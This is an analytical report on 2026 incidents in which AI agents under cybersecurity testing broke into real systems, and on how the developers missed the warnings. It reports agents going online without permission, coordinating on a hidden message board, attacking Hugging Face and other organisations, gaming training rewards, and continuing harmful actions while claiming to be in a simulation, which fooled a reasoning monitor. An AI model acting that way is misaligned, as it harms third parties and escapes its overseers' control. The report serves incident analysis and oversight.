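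OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, lists a series of earlier signs:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents on a shared software server. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and others going online without permission. |
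| 27 June | A security alarm goes off. Responders trace it to agents using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic crashes the server, responders find signs of an intruder with administrator control and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
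| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI. Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack. |

OpenAI made that connection nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after one of its teams saw the agents misbehaving. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

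The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing and only had to decide whether it mattered. Stopping a test would have done little harm. However, OpenAI did not publish its reasons, and the hindsight objection applies here too, since we don't know how many similar alarms had been harmless.

After the server crashed, OpenAI fixed the security flaws it had found there. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. They closed one route to the internet and restarted the agents, which were good at finding new routes and were back online within about a day.

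OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this. When the intended tools did not work, agents in training sometimes searched their surroundings for another way to finish the task, and some were rewarded for it. OpenAI later found that this behavior had become more common during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the attack.

The test gave the agents more reason to look for another way. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators say some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

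The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about the staff. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI unpaid, although they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the company's response and the incidents in May, and it could remove confidential material. The history of missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent warnings that make it look careless but may have left some out.

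### Anthropic's unread logs

OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

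The company Irregular had built these tests, in which a model had to find a secret on the computers of a fictional company. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the model attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran the software before the site's automatic security removed it about an hour later.

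Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR to examine. The incident had happened in January, and the July search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's staff had received an alarm but misjudged it, so detection failed on the condition of response. At Anthropic it failed on revealability, because the evidence was in logs that nobody had read closely enough. Mythos 5 had even written that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real.

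In general, Anthropic had run automatic reviews on only a sample of its test records. If reviewers pick a share s of the records at random, their chance of including at least one of the six bad runs is:

1 − (1 − s)⁶

| Share of records reviewed | Chance of including a bad run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even if a bad run is in the sample, the reviewers still have to recognise it.

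Anthropic had responded to other warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company discarded three days of a model's training because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some faulty tasks stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also admits that its security work that spring overlooked tests, especially those run with outside companies.

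Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was too reassuring. It described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment was more critical of the models. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

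Automatic monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tried a new type that reads a model's reasoning after a run ends, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which watch a model's actions and can block them as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Did the companies share a weakness?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release. One possible common cause is a shared supplier. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, and a mistake in a supplier's test could affect every developer that runs it. To show that this had happened, investigators would have to find the same wrong setting behind each company's incident, not just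 the same supplier.

A shared supplier cannot explain every case. OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own servers. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

In these cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had both removed safeguards to see what their models could do. Some tasks had no legitimate solution that the model could reach, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere. Both companies also watched these tests less closely than some of their other work. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used, and Anthropic notes that a test full of fictional targets can seem low-risk.

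People at both companies apparently assumed that nothing real could happen in a test. In Reason's terms, this assumption is a latent condition, and it weakens several protections at once. If people believe the targets are imaginary, there seems little point in checking the internet connection, reading every log or answering every alarm. The assumption would have been a poor predictor of break-ins, though, since nearly all of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed ended without one.

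### Six lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger. In the paper's view, a model can score well on AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of performance, and still be part of a dangerous system, because safety also depends on the people, incentives and rules around it.

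They describe six "unlearned lessons", which the table compares with the cases above:

| Lesson | What goes wrong | Fit with these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | People underestimate a danger, often because information is scattered. | Strong. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board, and Anthropic left its tests out of its security work. |
| Incentives | Growth, profit or deadlines outweigh safety. | Partial. Users' approval outweighed the GPT-4o testers, but OpenAI's account does not show commercial pressure. |
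| Permanent rush | Work moves too fast for proper checks. | Partial. Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, and OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding the intruder. |
| No bad news | People hide or suppress unwelcome findings. | Weak. The GPT-4o testers spoke up, and OpenAI considered what they said. |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that work separately do harm together. | Strong for GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked useful. Weaker for the break-ins, where some parts were faulty. |
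| Kick the can | Designers and managers push responsibility onto operators or users. | Weak. Anthropic said it would make its fixes as if the responsibility were its own. |

The two weak results mean little, because a company is unlikely to write in its own report that a manager silenced someone or shifted the blame. The strong results also need caution, because the six lessons are so broad that at least one would probably fit almost any accident. A blind review, like the one suggested for Boeing's bearing file, could test the list by mixing accidents with uneventful projects. If the uneventful projects showed nearly as many of the lessons, the list would be of little use for prevention.

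Kroll and colleagues also write that letting people raise a concern is not enough. The organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, instead of arguing about each one when it comes up. This point fits these cases better than the list does. The GPT-4o testers could raise concerns, and the alarm of 27 June reached people who could have stopped the test, but no rule made either warning decisive.

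Their example of such a rule is the "error budget" that large internet companies use. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has failed for that long, engineers can delay new features without having to argue for the delay again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult.

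Kroll and colleagues also reject James Reason's Swiss cheese model, because they think it assumes that failures are random. Whether or not that is fair to Reason, the criticism matters for OpenAI's plan to protect its tests with several independent layers. Hundreds of agents sharing what they learn would search for holes in those layers, so a calculation that assumes the holes line up only by chance would underestimate the danger.

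### Is this how warnings should work?

These incidents can also be read as a success, because the companies found them, published them and changed course. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack on 25 July, and later paused some other training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks, and was the second leading AI company to disclose such a pause. Anthropic also suspended its outside cybersecurity tests until it had new protections.

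The AI companies handled missed warnings better than Boeing did with the MD-11. Boeing's judgement that a broken bearing was "not a safety issue" stood for 18 years, until a crash killed 15 people. OpenAI published a dated list of the signs it had missed within seven weeks of the attack. OpenAI's first announcement also led Anthropic to search its own records, and preparing those records for METR uncovered the fourth incident. With the MD-11, one company's report rarely exposed faults at another.

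The weak point in this reading is that milder signs had not been enough, and it took an actual break-in to prompt action. Anthropic started looking only because of what had happened at OpenAI. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught its incidents. OpenAI has a better defence, because its own alarm on 19 July started the investigation and its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It might have made the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, though still a week after the attack.

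One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. On that view, a quick response afterwards is welcome but does not show that the next warning will come in time.

After GPT-4o, OpenAI had already promised to take vague warnings more seriously when deciding whether to launch a model. That promise did not cover the alarm of June 2026, which concerned a test. James Reason advised correcting the general weakness instead of each unsafe act. Here, the general weakness was that staff needed a strong justification to stop but no particular justification to continue.

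OpenAI's new rules partly reverse this. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company is also working on a system that would stop a test if nobody answers the alarm. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because the engineers already knew what they were looking for.

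### What would show that the lessons held?

A year without a reported break-in would not be enough evidence, since Anthropic could have reported a clean record until July. Drills would be better evidence. A company could plant fake escapes in its test records without telling the people on duty, then measure how many they catch and how quickly they stop the test. If they caught all 20 fake escapes, the company could say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. The drills would have to include cases where the model writes that it is in a simulation.

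The number of unnecessary pauses would also be informative, because a rule to stop when in doubt will sometimes stop harmless work. If a company reported hundreds of serious alarms and no unnecessary pauses, its staff might be finding reasons to dismiss alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did with the faulty training tasks. For launches, the clearest sign that OpenAI was heeding testers' warnings would be an update it held back because testers were uneasy, even though users liked it.

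The models' behaviour also still needs to improve. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always first identified the environment as simulated, and this time they were right. But 30% is far too high to rely on a model's restraint if the internet connection is open again.

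Outsiders could check more than they did in July. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, look at records from other periods and hear confidential information from employees. A similar investigation at OpenAI could examine what happened to the observations of 26 May and why the test continued on 27 June.
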